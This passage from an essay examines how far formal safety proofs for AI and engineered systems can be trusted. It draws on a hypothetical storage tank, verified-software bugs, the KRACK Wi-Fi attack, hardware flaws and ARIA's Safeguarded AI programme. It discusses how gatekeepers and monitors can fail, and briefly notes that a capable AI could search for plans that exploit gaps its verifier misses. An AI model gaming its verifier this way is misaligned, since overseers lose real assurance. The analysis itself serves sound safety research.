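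In 2011, Michael Devitt accepted that theories usually have serious unconceived alternatives but denied that this should lead to general distrust. He argued that scientists now have better methods and instruments than their predecessors, so the failures of earlier theories are weak evidence against today's. Ludwig Fahrbach made a quantitative version of the argument the same year. Scientific output has doubled roughly every 15 to 20 years. Even at the slower rate, seven eighths of all the scientific work done by 2010 dates from after 1950, and Fahrbach argued that hardly any of the most successful theories have been abandoned since then. Most of Stanford's examples come from the much smaller body of earlier work.

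Counting publications makes the historical sample fairer, but it is a weak measure of how thoroughly scientists have searched for alternatives. Thousands of papers may repeat the same kind of test, as thousands of weighings of air would have done. Recent theories have also had less time to fail. Stanford has argued that peer review, professional careers and expensive shared projects have made scientists more conservative about which ideas they pursue. If so, better instruments may help scientists find alternatives while a narrower search for ideas hinders them, and nobody can tell from the growth of science alone which effect is larger.

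P. D. Magnus initially questioned whether Stanford's argument added much to an older one, which infers that present theories are probably false because many past theories were. In 2010 he gave it more credit. He argued that unconceived alternatives help explain why science fails when it does, but that because the historical record is mixed, they justify doubt about some theories and fields, not about most of science. Schuler and Severo reach a similar conclusion about underdetermination in general. They argue that its weaker and more plausible versions give evidence that scientific theories systematically have unknown alternatives, but do not justify a general disbelief in those theories.

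Magnus's later view seems the most useful for safety. An engineer can rely on Newton's mechanics to model a bridge, even though physicists have replaced it, because the newer theories give practically the same answers for bridges. People who model economies or ecosystems have no comparable record of success. The historical argument gives them a reason to expect omissions, but it doesn't provide a number for a safety certificate, because Stanford counts changes of fundamental theory rather than accidents per year of service.

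### Carroll's argument about everyday physics

The American physicist Sean Carroll has made an unusually strong case that one kind of unconceived factor does not exist. He argues that physicists already know all the basic particles and forces that matter in everyday life, which are those described by the Standard Model of particle physics, plus gravity as general relativity describes it when it is weak. He allows that many particles may remain undiscovered, but argues that experiments would already have revealed any particle or force strong enough to affect people, tables or storage tanks.

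Ordinary matter consists of electrons and atomic nuclei, which are made of protons and neutrons. A new particle can affect ordinary matter only if it interacts with at least one of these. Suppose the particle, X, can bounce off an electron. In quantum field theory, a relation called *crossing symmetry* links this process to another, in which an electron meets its antiparticle, the positron, and the two turn into an X and an anti-X. If the first process is strong, the second must be too at high enough energies. Physicists have collided electrons and positrons in enormous numbers, so they should have produced X.

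A new particle could escape this reasoning in two main ways. It could interact so weakly that colliders rarely produce it, but then it would also rarely affect ordinary matter. Trillions of neutrinos, for example, pass through each person every second without noticeable effect. Or the particle could be too heavy for colliders to produce, but the heavier a particle is, the shorter the range of any force it carries. At a mass equivalent to 10¹¹ electronvolts or more, the range is less than a five-hundredth of the width of a proton. A very light particle could carry a long-range force, but sensitive measurements of the forces between ordinary objects would have revealed it unless it was extremely weak.

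Carroll's claim covers processes with energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts per particle, away from black holes and similar extremes. Breaking a chemical bond takes less than 10 electronvolts. The experiments therefore covered energies far above those of everyday life, as if engineers had tested a tank at many times its maximum working pressure. The inert-factor argument is weak when the observed conditions include the conditions of use and extend far beyond them.

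Carroll relies on quantum field theory, which may itself have an unconceived alternative, as Stanford's argument suggests. Physicists do expect a deeper theory to replace it near black holes. But any replacement must agree with the experiments that quantum field theory has passed, some of them to better than one part in a hundred million. It could change what physicists think matter fundamentally is while leaving nearly all predictions about tables and tanks unchanged, and safety depends on those predictions.

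### From basic laws to safety proofs

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro uses Carroll's argument to defend proofs of safety. Critics had objected that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete formal rules from which to prove anything about a real system. Omohundro replied that the basic rules are complete for everyday conditions, and that each branch of engineering has its own models, which experiments and theory connect to those rules. He expects AI systems to help write these models in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), he planned a document to explain how the levels, from basic rules to engineering models, fit together. Jobst Heitzig answered on the same mailing list that people can only prove things about a formal model, and that since every model is wrong to some extent, it is unclear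 what such a proof guarantees.

Omohundro's reply answers one kind of doubt. If somebody objects that an unknown force of nature might burst a certified tank at 85 °C, the engineers can cite Carroll's argument. They can't use it to rule out the contaminant, because contaminated liquid obeys the Standard Model exactly as clean liquid does, and no law of physics determines which of the two a supplier has delivered. Argon, too, consists of ordinary protons, neutrons and electrons, but nobody could have learned from the laws governing those particles that Rayleigh's nitrogen contained 1.2 per cent argon.

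Even if the engineers knew what was in the tank, they could not calculate its behaviour directly from the basic laws. A single oxygen nucleus contains 16 protons and neutrons, and even its properties are extremely difficult to calculate from the theory of quarks. Engineers instead use a series of approximations, from nuclei to atoms, then to chemistry, and then to the flow of liquids.

Defenders of the approach point out that scientists usually know what each approximation ignores. For example, nobody includes the gravity between water molecules when calculating the freezing point of water, because a short calculation shows that it is far too weak to matter. This is a good reason to trust well-studied approximations, but someone has to identify an effect before calculating that it is negligible. Engineers also choose many approximations because those approximations worked in similar cases,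 which is weaker evidence that they will work in a new one.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) show that a factor can be dangerous without involving new physics. Manufacturers adopted them as refrigerants from about 1930 because they were not very toxic and were stable, hardly reacting with anything in kitchens and factories. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Scientists had known the basic laws governing these reactions for decades, but that knowledge had not led anyone to ask where the gas went after it leaked.

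Molina and Rowland's work also counts against pessimism, because they predicted ozone loss from known chemistry before anyone had measured it. But their account was incomplete. In 1985, British scientists reported much greater ozone loss over Antarctica than existing models had predicted. The models had left out reactions on the surface of ice particles in polar clouds.

Knowing the complete basic laws of physics would help even less with outcomes that a specification omits. A proof about the household robot could in principle track every particle in the home, including those in the camera and its transmitter, without any reference to privacy. The description would include the leaked footage, but someone would still have to identify which arrangements of particles amount to a stranger watching the residents and decide that the specification should forbid them.

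## Safety guarantees that allow for unknown influences, and how verified systems have fared

Engineers can allow for influences on a storage tank that they haven't identified. They might prove, for example, that the tank stays safe even if something heats the liquid a little faster than their formula predicts. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI often cite margins like this one in reply to critics.

### Whether a proof only moves the doubt

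Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that someone who proves a system safe relative to a world model hasn't solved the safety problem but only "moved it around a bit", because they still have to show that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what might go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. He still wants formal verification to be one approach among several, and he maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for checking programs against properties that should always hold.

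Threat modelling has a similar weakness, because a list of threats contains only those somebody thought of. But it takes much less work than building a formal model, and people are unlikely to mistake the list for a guarantee.

Andrew Dickson, another critic, gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers had formally verified the onboard software, but their guarantee covered only mistakes in the program, not the landing itself or even a short circuit in the computer that ran the program. Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, quotes him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

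Ammann accepts that every guarantee concerns a model and that no model is perfect, but she argues that a claim can be accurate without being exact. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" may be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. A model made of such claims can be a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly others.

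The two sides disagree sharply about biology. Some advocates of formal methods want DNA synthesizers to refuse any sequence that hasn't been proven harmless. Dickson thinks such a proof would require simulating the whole human body. Ammann answers that one could show a virus can't infect people without predicting the course of an illness, by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pairing lets the virus in. Because this check is conservative, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

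She answers the demand for a complete simulation well. But the check is sound only if biologists know all the relevant proteins and all the routes of entry. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that they are anywhere near knowing all this, and says about 40 per cent of the RNA in people is still unidentified.

Ammann considers the method best suited to fields that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as managing electricity grids and supply chains. She thinks it is less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular people do, and she doesn't recommend it for chatbots.

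Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every safety method rests on assumptions. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers testing alone, but it doesn't help an auditor decide how far to trust a particular certificate.

They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This gives some reason for optimism, but a plan needs an accurate model only of the things it depends on. A burglar who understands a building's alarm may know nothing about the faulty wiring that will burn the building down. Even if an AI system had a good enough model, people would still have to get it into a form they could check.

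### How a margin can cover an unnamed factor

Suppose the heater in the storage tank raises the temperature by h kelvins per minute. (A kelvin (K) is the same size as a degree Celsius.) The engineers model the temperature change over one minute as h + q, where q may be any number between −0.5 and 0.5. They don't specify what causes q, which could be sunshine, friction from a stirrer, a warm pipe nearby, or something nobody has thought of. A proof that holds for every permitted q covers all of these, as long as their combined effect stays within the range.

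The engineers can also leave some probabilities unspecified, which computer scientists call *nondeterminism*. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to model people, whose behaviour is too complicated to predict. The model for a household robot could let the residents take any action from a large set, and the proof would have to hold for every one.

The formal definition of soundness has four parts. Let x be the real state of the tank, and α(x) its description in the model, which here consists of temperature, flow and pressure. Let F(x) be the set of real states the tank could be in a minute later, and G(s) the set of descriptions that the model allows a minute after description s. The model is sound if, for every real state x and every x′ in F(x),

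α(x′) is in G(α(x)).

If this condition holds, the model allows whatever the tank does in the first minute, then whatever it does in the second, and so on. The model's histories therefore include every real history of the tank. If none of the model's histories reaches a dangerous pressure, neither will the tank. Dalrymple and colleagues give a version of the definition with probabilities, but the reasoning is the same.

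The verifier can't prove that the condition holds, because the condition refers to F and the verifier receives only G. For example, two tanks may look identical when one holds clean liquid and the other holds contaminated liquid. If engineers use the same G and the same proof for both, G may be sound for the first tank and unsound for the second, and no calculation that uses G alone could reveal which tank is which.

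Engineers can prove that a simple model is sound relative to a more detailed one. The most ambitious proof would show that the model is sound relative to the basic laws of physics that Carroll defends, but someone would still have to find out what the tank contains.

Dickson similarly asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system. These could show that nobody has altered a program or swapped a chip, but not what a supplier has pumped into a tank.

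### Four ways to protect the tank

Suppose the heating rate never differed from the formula by more than 0.3 K per minute in the 3,000 test runs between 20 and 70 °C. A margin of 0.5 K per minute then looks generous. The engineers want to start at 75 °C and run the heater for ten minutes at 1 K per minute. With the margin, the temperature can rise by at most 1.5 K per minute, so they prove that it won't exceed 75 + 10 × 1.5 = 90 °C, which they consider safe.

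If the liquid is contaminated, a reaction adds 4 K per minute above 80 °C. The tank reaches 80 °C after five minutes and then warms by 5 K per minute, so after ten minutes it is at 105 °C. Turning off the heater won't stop the reaction. The proof contains no mistake, but the margin was one eighth of what the engineers needed. They could not have learned this from any run below 70 °C.

A margin of 4 K per minute would have covered the contaminant's effect. The tank could then have reached 125 °C in the model, and the engineers would have rejected the plan. But they would have had no reason to choose 4 rather than 2 or 20. With a margin of 20, the modeled tank could overheat within minutes even with the heater off, so hardly any plan would pass.

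The engineers could instead keep the tank below 70 °C. Suppose the controller checks the temperature every minute, and at 68 °C it turns the heater off and the cooling on. Under the original margin, the temperature can't rise above 69.5 °C between checks. The proof then requires the model to be sound only below 70 °C, where the engineers have tested it. If temperature alone triggers the reaction, this limit protects the tank even from a contaminant that nobody has thought of, which answers the inert-factor argument.

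The protection works only if the controller can avoid the trigger. The residue in the lining reacts with another supplier's additive, and might do so at 40 °C. A fire next door could heat the tank whatever the controller does. The factory also gives up whatever it hoped to gain by running the tank hotter. For an AI system, the same approach would mean restricting it to situations like those in its tests, which is hard if people want to use it for new kinds of work.

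A runtime monitor could help with the hotter plan. Suppose it raises an alarm when the temperature rises by more than 1.5 K in a minute, and the alarm starts emergency cooling that removes 10 K per minute. Suppose also that the reaction speeds up as it heats the liquid, adding 4 K in the first minute above 80 °C, 8 K in the second and 16 K in the third. The cooling will bring the temperature down if it starts by the second minute, but it is too weak if it starts in the third. The monitor can prevent an accident only if the factor leaves a trace, and the monitor detects it and responds, before the damage is beyond repair.

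Ammann gives an example where this is easy. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three imaginary springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. Nobody has certified how accurate the springs are, but a monitor could detect when the ball behaves unexpectedly and switch to a backup controller. If the monitor reacts too late, the robot loses a point, and there will be thousands more points to learn from.

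The fourth option is a design in which an advanced controller runs the system only while a simpler one could still bring it back to safety. As Ammann explains, the verifier then only has to look a few steps ahead and check that the simpler controller could still recover, instead of proving that everything the advanced controller might do is safe. This makes the proof much easier, but engineers use the same world model to work out when recovery is possible. If they calculate that the ordinary cooling can bring the tank back to safety from 95 °C, they will allow it to reach 95 °C, which may be too late if the liquid is contaminated.

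### Model invalidation

Engineers who design automatic controllers have worked with margins like these for decades. They take a formula, add an unknown part of limited size, and look for a controller that works whatever the unknown part is. In 1992, Roy Smith and John Doyle described a way to check the limit against experimental data. They search for an unknown part within the limit that, together with a permitted amount of noise, would reproduce the data. If none exists, the data refute the model. Finding one shows only that the model is consistent with that experiment, so many engineers prefer the name *model invalidation* to "model validation".

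In 1994 Kameshwar Poolla and colleagues worked out the conditions for measurements taken over time. Their simplest case has no noise, and an unknown part that may change over time but can't respond to future inputs. Let u₁, u₂, … be the inputs, such as heater settings, and y₁, y₂, … the gaps between the readings and the formula. An unknown part that never amplifies its input by more than a factor of γ can explain the data if, and only if, for every k,

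y₁² + … + y_k² ≤ γ² (u₁² + … + u_k²).

Suppose the engineers claim that γ is at most 0.1, and set the heater to 3 units and then to 4. The claim requires the square root of the left side to be at most 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 after the first reading and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 after the second. Gaps of 0.2 and 0.4 give 0.2 and about 0.45, which are within these limits. Gaps of 0.2 and 0.5 give about 0.54 after the second reading, which exceeds the limit and refutes the claim.

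In the first case, the smallest γ that fits the data is about 0.089. The real γ may be larger, and further experiments may raise this figure but can never lower it. The data therefore give a lower limit on the size of the unknown part, but a safety certificate requires an upper limit.

A limit that has survived many attempts to refute it still deserves more trust than an untested one, at least under the conditions the engineers tested.

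### Putting a probability on a faulty model

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that the guarantee include the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose an engineer has reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that a policy is safe for n steps if the model is right. The engineer should then believe that the policy will be safe for those n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

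If we count each test run as one step, the rule of three means that 3,000 clean runs support an ε of 0.001, but no lower. Over a thousand steps, this gives 0.999^1000, or about 0.37.

| Steps | Guaranteed probability of safety if ε = 0.001 | Clean runs needed to guarantee 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | about 3,000 |
| 100 | 90.5% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | about 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | about 3 million |

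These percentages are lower limits, so the tank may be much safer. Many errors in a model do no harm, and errors tend to occur together. For example, if only contamination could make the model wrong, and its probability is 1 in 100, the model has a 99 per cent chance of being right throughout, whether the tank runs for ten steps or ten thousand.

The formula can overstate the guarantee. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that no error has happened yet. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guarantee is 1 − nε, which falls to zero after a thousand steps.

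Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a short period and verifying it again before the next. A period of ten steps has a guarantee of 99 per cent, but the guarantee for a hundred such periods in a row falls to 37 per cent, unless people learn something between periods that would reveal an error in the model.

All of this assumes that future conditions resemble those in the tests. The engineers cannot determine ε for a hot day from cool runs, however many they do, so they would have to estimate it from what chemists know about the liquid and its origin.

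### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Computer scientists have a record of what goes wrong after they prove a program correct. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each lets a group of computers keep copies of the same data and came with machine-checked proofs. The researchers read the code, tested the systems with disrupted network traffic and damaged files, and reported their findings to the developers.

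They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong data.

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the systems' surroundings. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the system sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A single lost update could leave a server permanently out of date. On a network that never lost anything, this mistake would have had no effect, and ordinary tests would not have revealed it. Verdi's developers had assumed that a server would always receive a request in one piece, so the server crashed when part of a request arrived first.

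The bugs in the tools are more alarming in principle. If the program that searched for IronFleet's proofs crashed, another tool misread the result and reported success, even for a plainly wrong program. One of Chapar's specifications contained a check that could never fail, because it tested something the program had already established.

None of the 16 bugs was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers agree on the data. Fonseca and colleagues had looked specifically for such bugs and spent more than eight months on the search. In a sample of 555 bugs that users and developers had reported over one year in four unverified systems, they found 12 in protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were much larger, had far more users and were not prototypes. Even so, the result is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied.

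Everyone in the field knows that networks lose messages, so these omissions were oversights, which are easier to find than influences nobody has imagined. Most of the bugs were in a few hundred lines of code where verified and unverified parts met, and the researchers built a testing tool that could detect 13 of the bugs. A team can test its assumptions in this way if it knows where they are. The researchers did not look for factors that no computer scientist had yet thought of.

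### A flaw in Wi-Fi security

WPA2 has protected most Wi-Fi networks since the mid-2000s. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router, called the *handshake*, to agree on a secret key. It then uses the key to encrypt its traffic. In 2005 researchers published a proof that the handshake keeps the key secret, even from an attacker who can alter and repeat messages. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure as long as the device never uses the same number twice with the same key. The device ensures this by counting upwards from zero.

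In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Vanhoef and Piessens showed that the combination was insecure. If the router repeated one of its messages, a device could install the same key again and restart its count from zero. It would then reuse numbers, so an attacker could read some of the traffic.

The attacker never had to learn the key, so the proof about the handshake was still valid. The proof about encryption was valid too, but its condition no longer held. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that people had analysed the handshake and the encryption separately, and apparently nobody had looked closely at how they worked together. He also blames the official standard, which described the handshake in scattered fragments and was hard for outside researchers to obtain.

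The omitted variable was the counter. The model of the handshake didn't need one, and the proofs about encryption assumed it worked correctly. Each model was reasonable for its own purpose. Years of normal use hadn't exposed the problem, because a reused number does no visible harm until somebody exploits it.

Vanhoef and Piessens had argued only informally that the first repairs would work, and in 2018 they found new attacks that bypassed them. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built the first formal model detailed enough to show the attacks. It includes the handshake, the encryption, a power-saving mode and how they interact. They also had to drop the common simplification that an attacker can't learn anything from encrypted messages without the key, and let the attacker benefit from reused numbers. They proved that the keys remain secret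 once the later repairs are in place.

Two people studying how devices behaved found the missing relation, and only then could anyone put it into a model. Once the model included it, the proof covered what informal reasoning had failed to cover, a whole class of attacks, including many that nobody had tried.

### Weaknesses below the level of the proof

Proofs about software normally assume that the hardware does what its manual describes. In January 2018, researchers disclosed a family of flaws in most modern processors, the best known being Spectre and Meltdown. A processor saves time by predicting which instructions it will need next and starting on them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the work can still slightly change how long later operations take. A malicious program may obtain another program's secret data by measuring those times.

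A proof that a program keeps a secret usually covers only the values the program writes and sends. If the model has no variable for time, it omits one of the program's outcomes, and the program can meet its specification while its timing reveals the secret. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core with some of the most thorough proofs in existence, had already stated that their proofs of confidentiality didn't cover timing leaks.

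A proof about a program assumes that a stored number stays the same until the program changes it, which leaves out physical disturbances in the memory chip. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip could disturb the electrical charge in neighbouring rows and change their data. They tested 129 memory modules from three manufacturers and produced errors in 110. The proof's assumption almost always holds in ordinary use, so this disturbance has almost no effect until somebody deliberately causes it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware.

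They suggest extending the proofs down to the hardware, so that sensors, memory and processors each have a proof based on physics. This would deal with the effects that physicists and engineers know about. It would also need many more assumptions about how factories make the parts, and a manufacturer may make one of them false by packing memory cells closer together.

An omitted variable is more dangerous when an attacker can exploit it than when it matters only by chance. In the storage tank, the contaminant has an effect only if the temperature happens to rise, but an attacker looks for the conditions in which a factor has an effect and then creates them. A capable AI system that searches for any plan its verifier will accept could do something similar without meaning any harm.

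### What proofs have prevented

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions for a processor. Most of it comes with a proof that the translation doesn't change what the code does. Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr (2011) tested it and other compilers with millions of randomly generated programs. Over three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, and every other compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong instructions without warning. They found no such error in the verified parts of CompCert, although they spent about six years of processor time looking.

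Testing did find mistakes in CompCert's unverified parts. One was in its model of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a certain number. For some programs, CompCert therefore produced an instruction that the processor could not represent. Another program rejected the instruction at the next stage, so the omission did no damage.

DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a programme called HACMS that used seL4 and other verified software in vehicles. Ammann reports that the verified parts held up when teams of experts repeatedly tried to break into real systems, including a helicopter. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes HACMS as proof that such software can be "made meaningfully secure". ARIA's assessment is not independent, because Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA, but the systems did face real attacks.

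Fonseca and colleagues give a plausible reason for such successes. In ordinary software, one programming mistake can cause a failure. A verified part fails only if someone has also made a mistake in the specification or the tools that hides the first one. This makes failures inside the verified part much rarer and explains why the remaining failures are so often at its edges. None of these systems had to predict the economy or the behaviour of a crowd, so their record is weak evidence about proofs that depend on such predictions.

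### Downer on unforeseeable accidents

In 2011, the sociologist John Downer coined the term *epistemic accidents* for accidents that happen because engineers had good reasons to believe something that turned out to be false. His main example is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its cabin roof in flight over Hawaii in 1988. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane.

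Engineers had expected a tear in the metal skin of such an aircraft to soon reach a strengthened part of the frame and turn aside, opening a small flap that would let the pressure out safely. They had tested this on pressurised fuselages. But the Aloha aircraft had made almost 90,000 flights, many through salty air on short hops. The glue between its panels had failed, and tiny cracks had formed at many rivets in a row. These cracks joined up, so the tear kept going instead of turning aside.

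Boeing had also pressurised a new section of fuselage more times than the aircraft was meant to fly, but that test didn't reproduce the years of damp and salt. In the terms used for the tank, ageing was an inert factor under the test conditions. Downer argues that engineers can't avoid this by testing more, because they have to decide which differences between a test and real use are important, using the same theories that the test is supposed to check.

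Somebody arguably should have foreseen this accident. The official investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme for missing the damage, and Boeing and the American aviation authority had already warned airlines about the joints. Those warnings show that engineers knew the joints could deteriorate, but not that anyone expected an aircraft to lose its roof. The example therefore supports Downer fairly well, though less clearly than his definition suggests.

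He expects such accidents to be more common in new kinds of technology, where engineers have less experience to correct their theories. People also learn a great deal from these accidents. After 1988, the American authorities introduced special inspections for ageing aircraft. Engineers and regulators could learn this way because one accident affected one aircraft, and thousands of others were still flying. An AI system that runs as many identical copies might fail in all of them at once, and a monitor would then have no earlier failure to learn from.

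### ARIA's programme since 2025

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024, hoping to show that AI could run important physical systems under mathematical guarantees. It hoped that success would help persuade governments to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a funding round for specialised AI systems. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in an interview with ARIA that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire the necessary skills anyway.

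The programme moved the £18 million meant for that work into tools for modelling and verification. It later cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and concentrated on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's programme page, eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and says that security problems have become more urgent. It doesn't say that models of physical systems proved too difficult, so the change is not evidence that the critics were right. But the programme will now produce less evidence about physical world models than originally planned. Software is an easier place to start because people wrote it and can read all of it, although the timing leaks and memory errors show that even a program depends on physical hardware.

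In the programme's second thesis, of May 2026, Ammann relies mainly on people to judge whether the model matches the world, using auditing tools and monitors that the programme is funding. She also wants outsiders to have good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in front of them. These measures are sensible, but they correspond to those in her reply to the critics and have the same limits.

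Because the causes at work in the climate, epidemics and the economy are uncertain, Ammann writes in the thesis that verifying models of them may require a weaker goal, shifting the target "from correctness to consistency". A consistency check could catch two parts of a climate model that use different values for the same quantity, but it could not have caught the missing reactions on polar clouds in the ozone models of the early 1980s, because leaving out a reaction everywhere creates no inconsistency.
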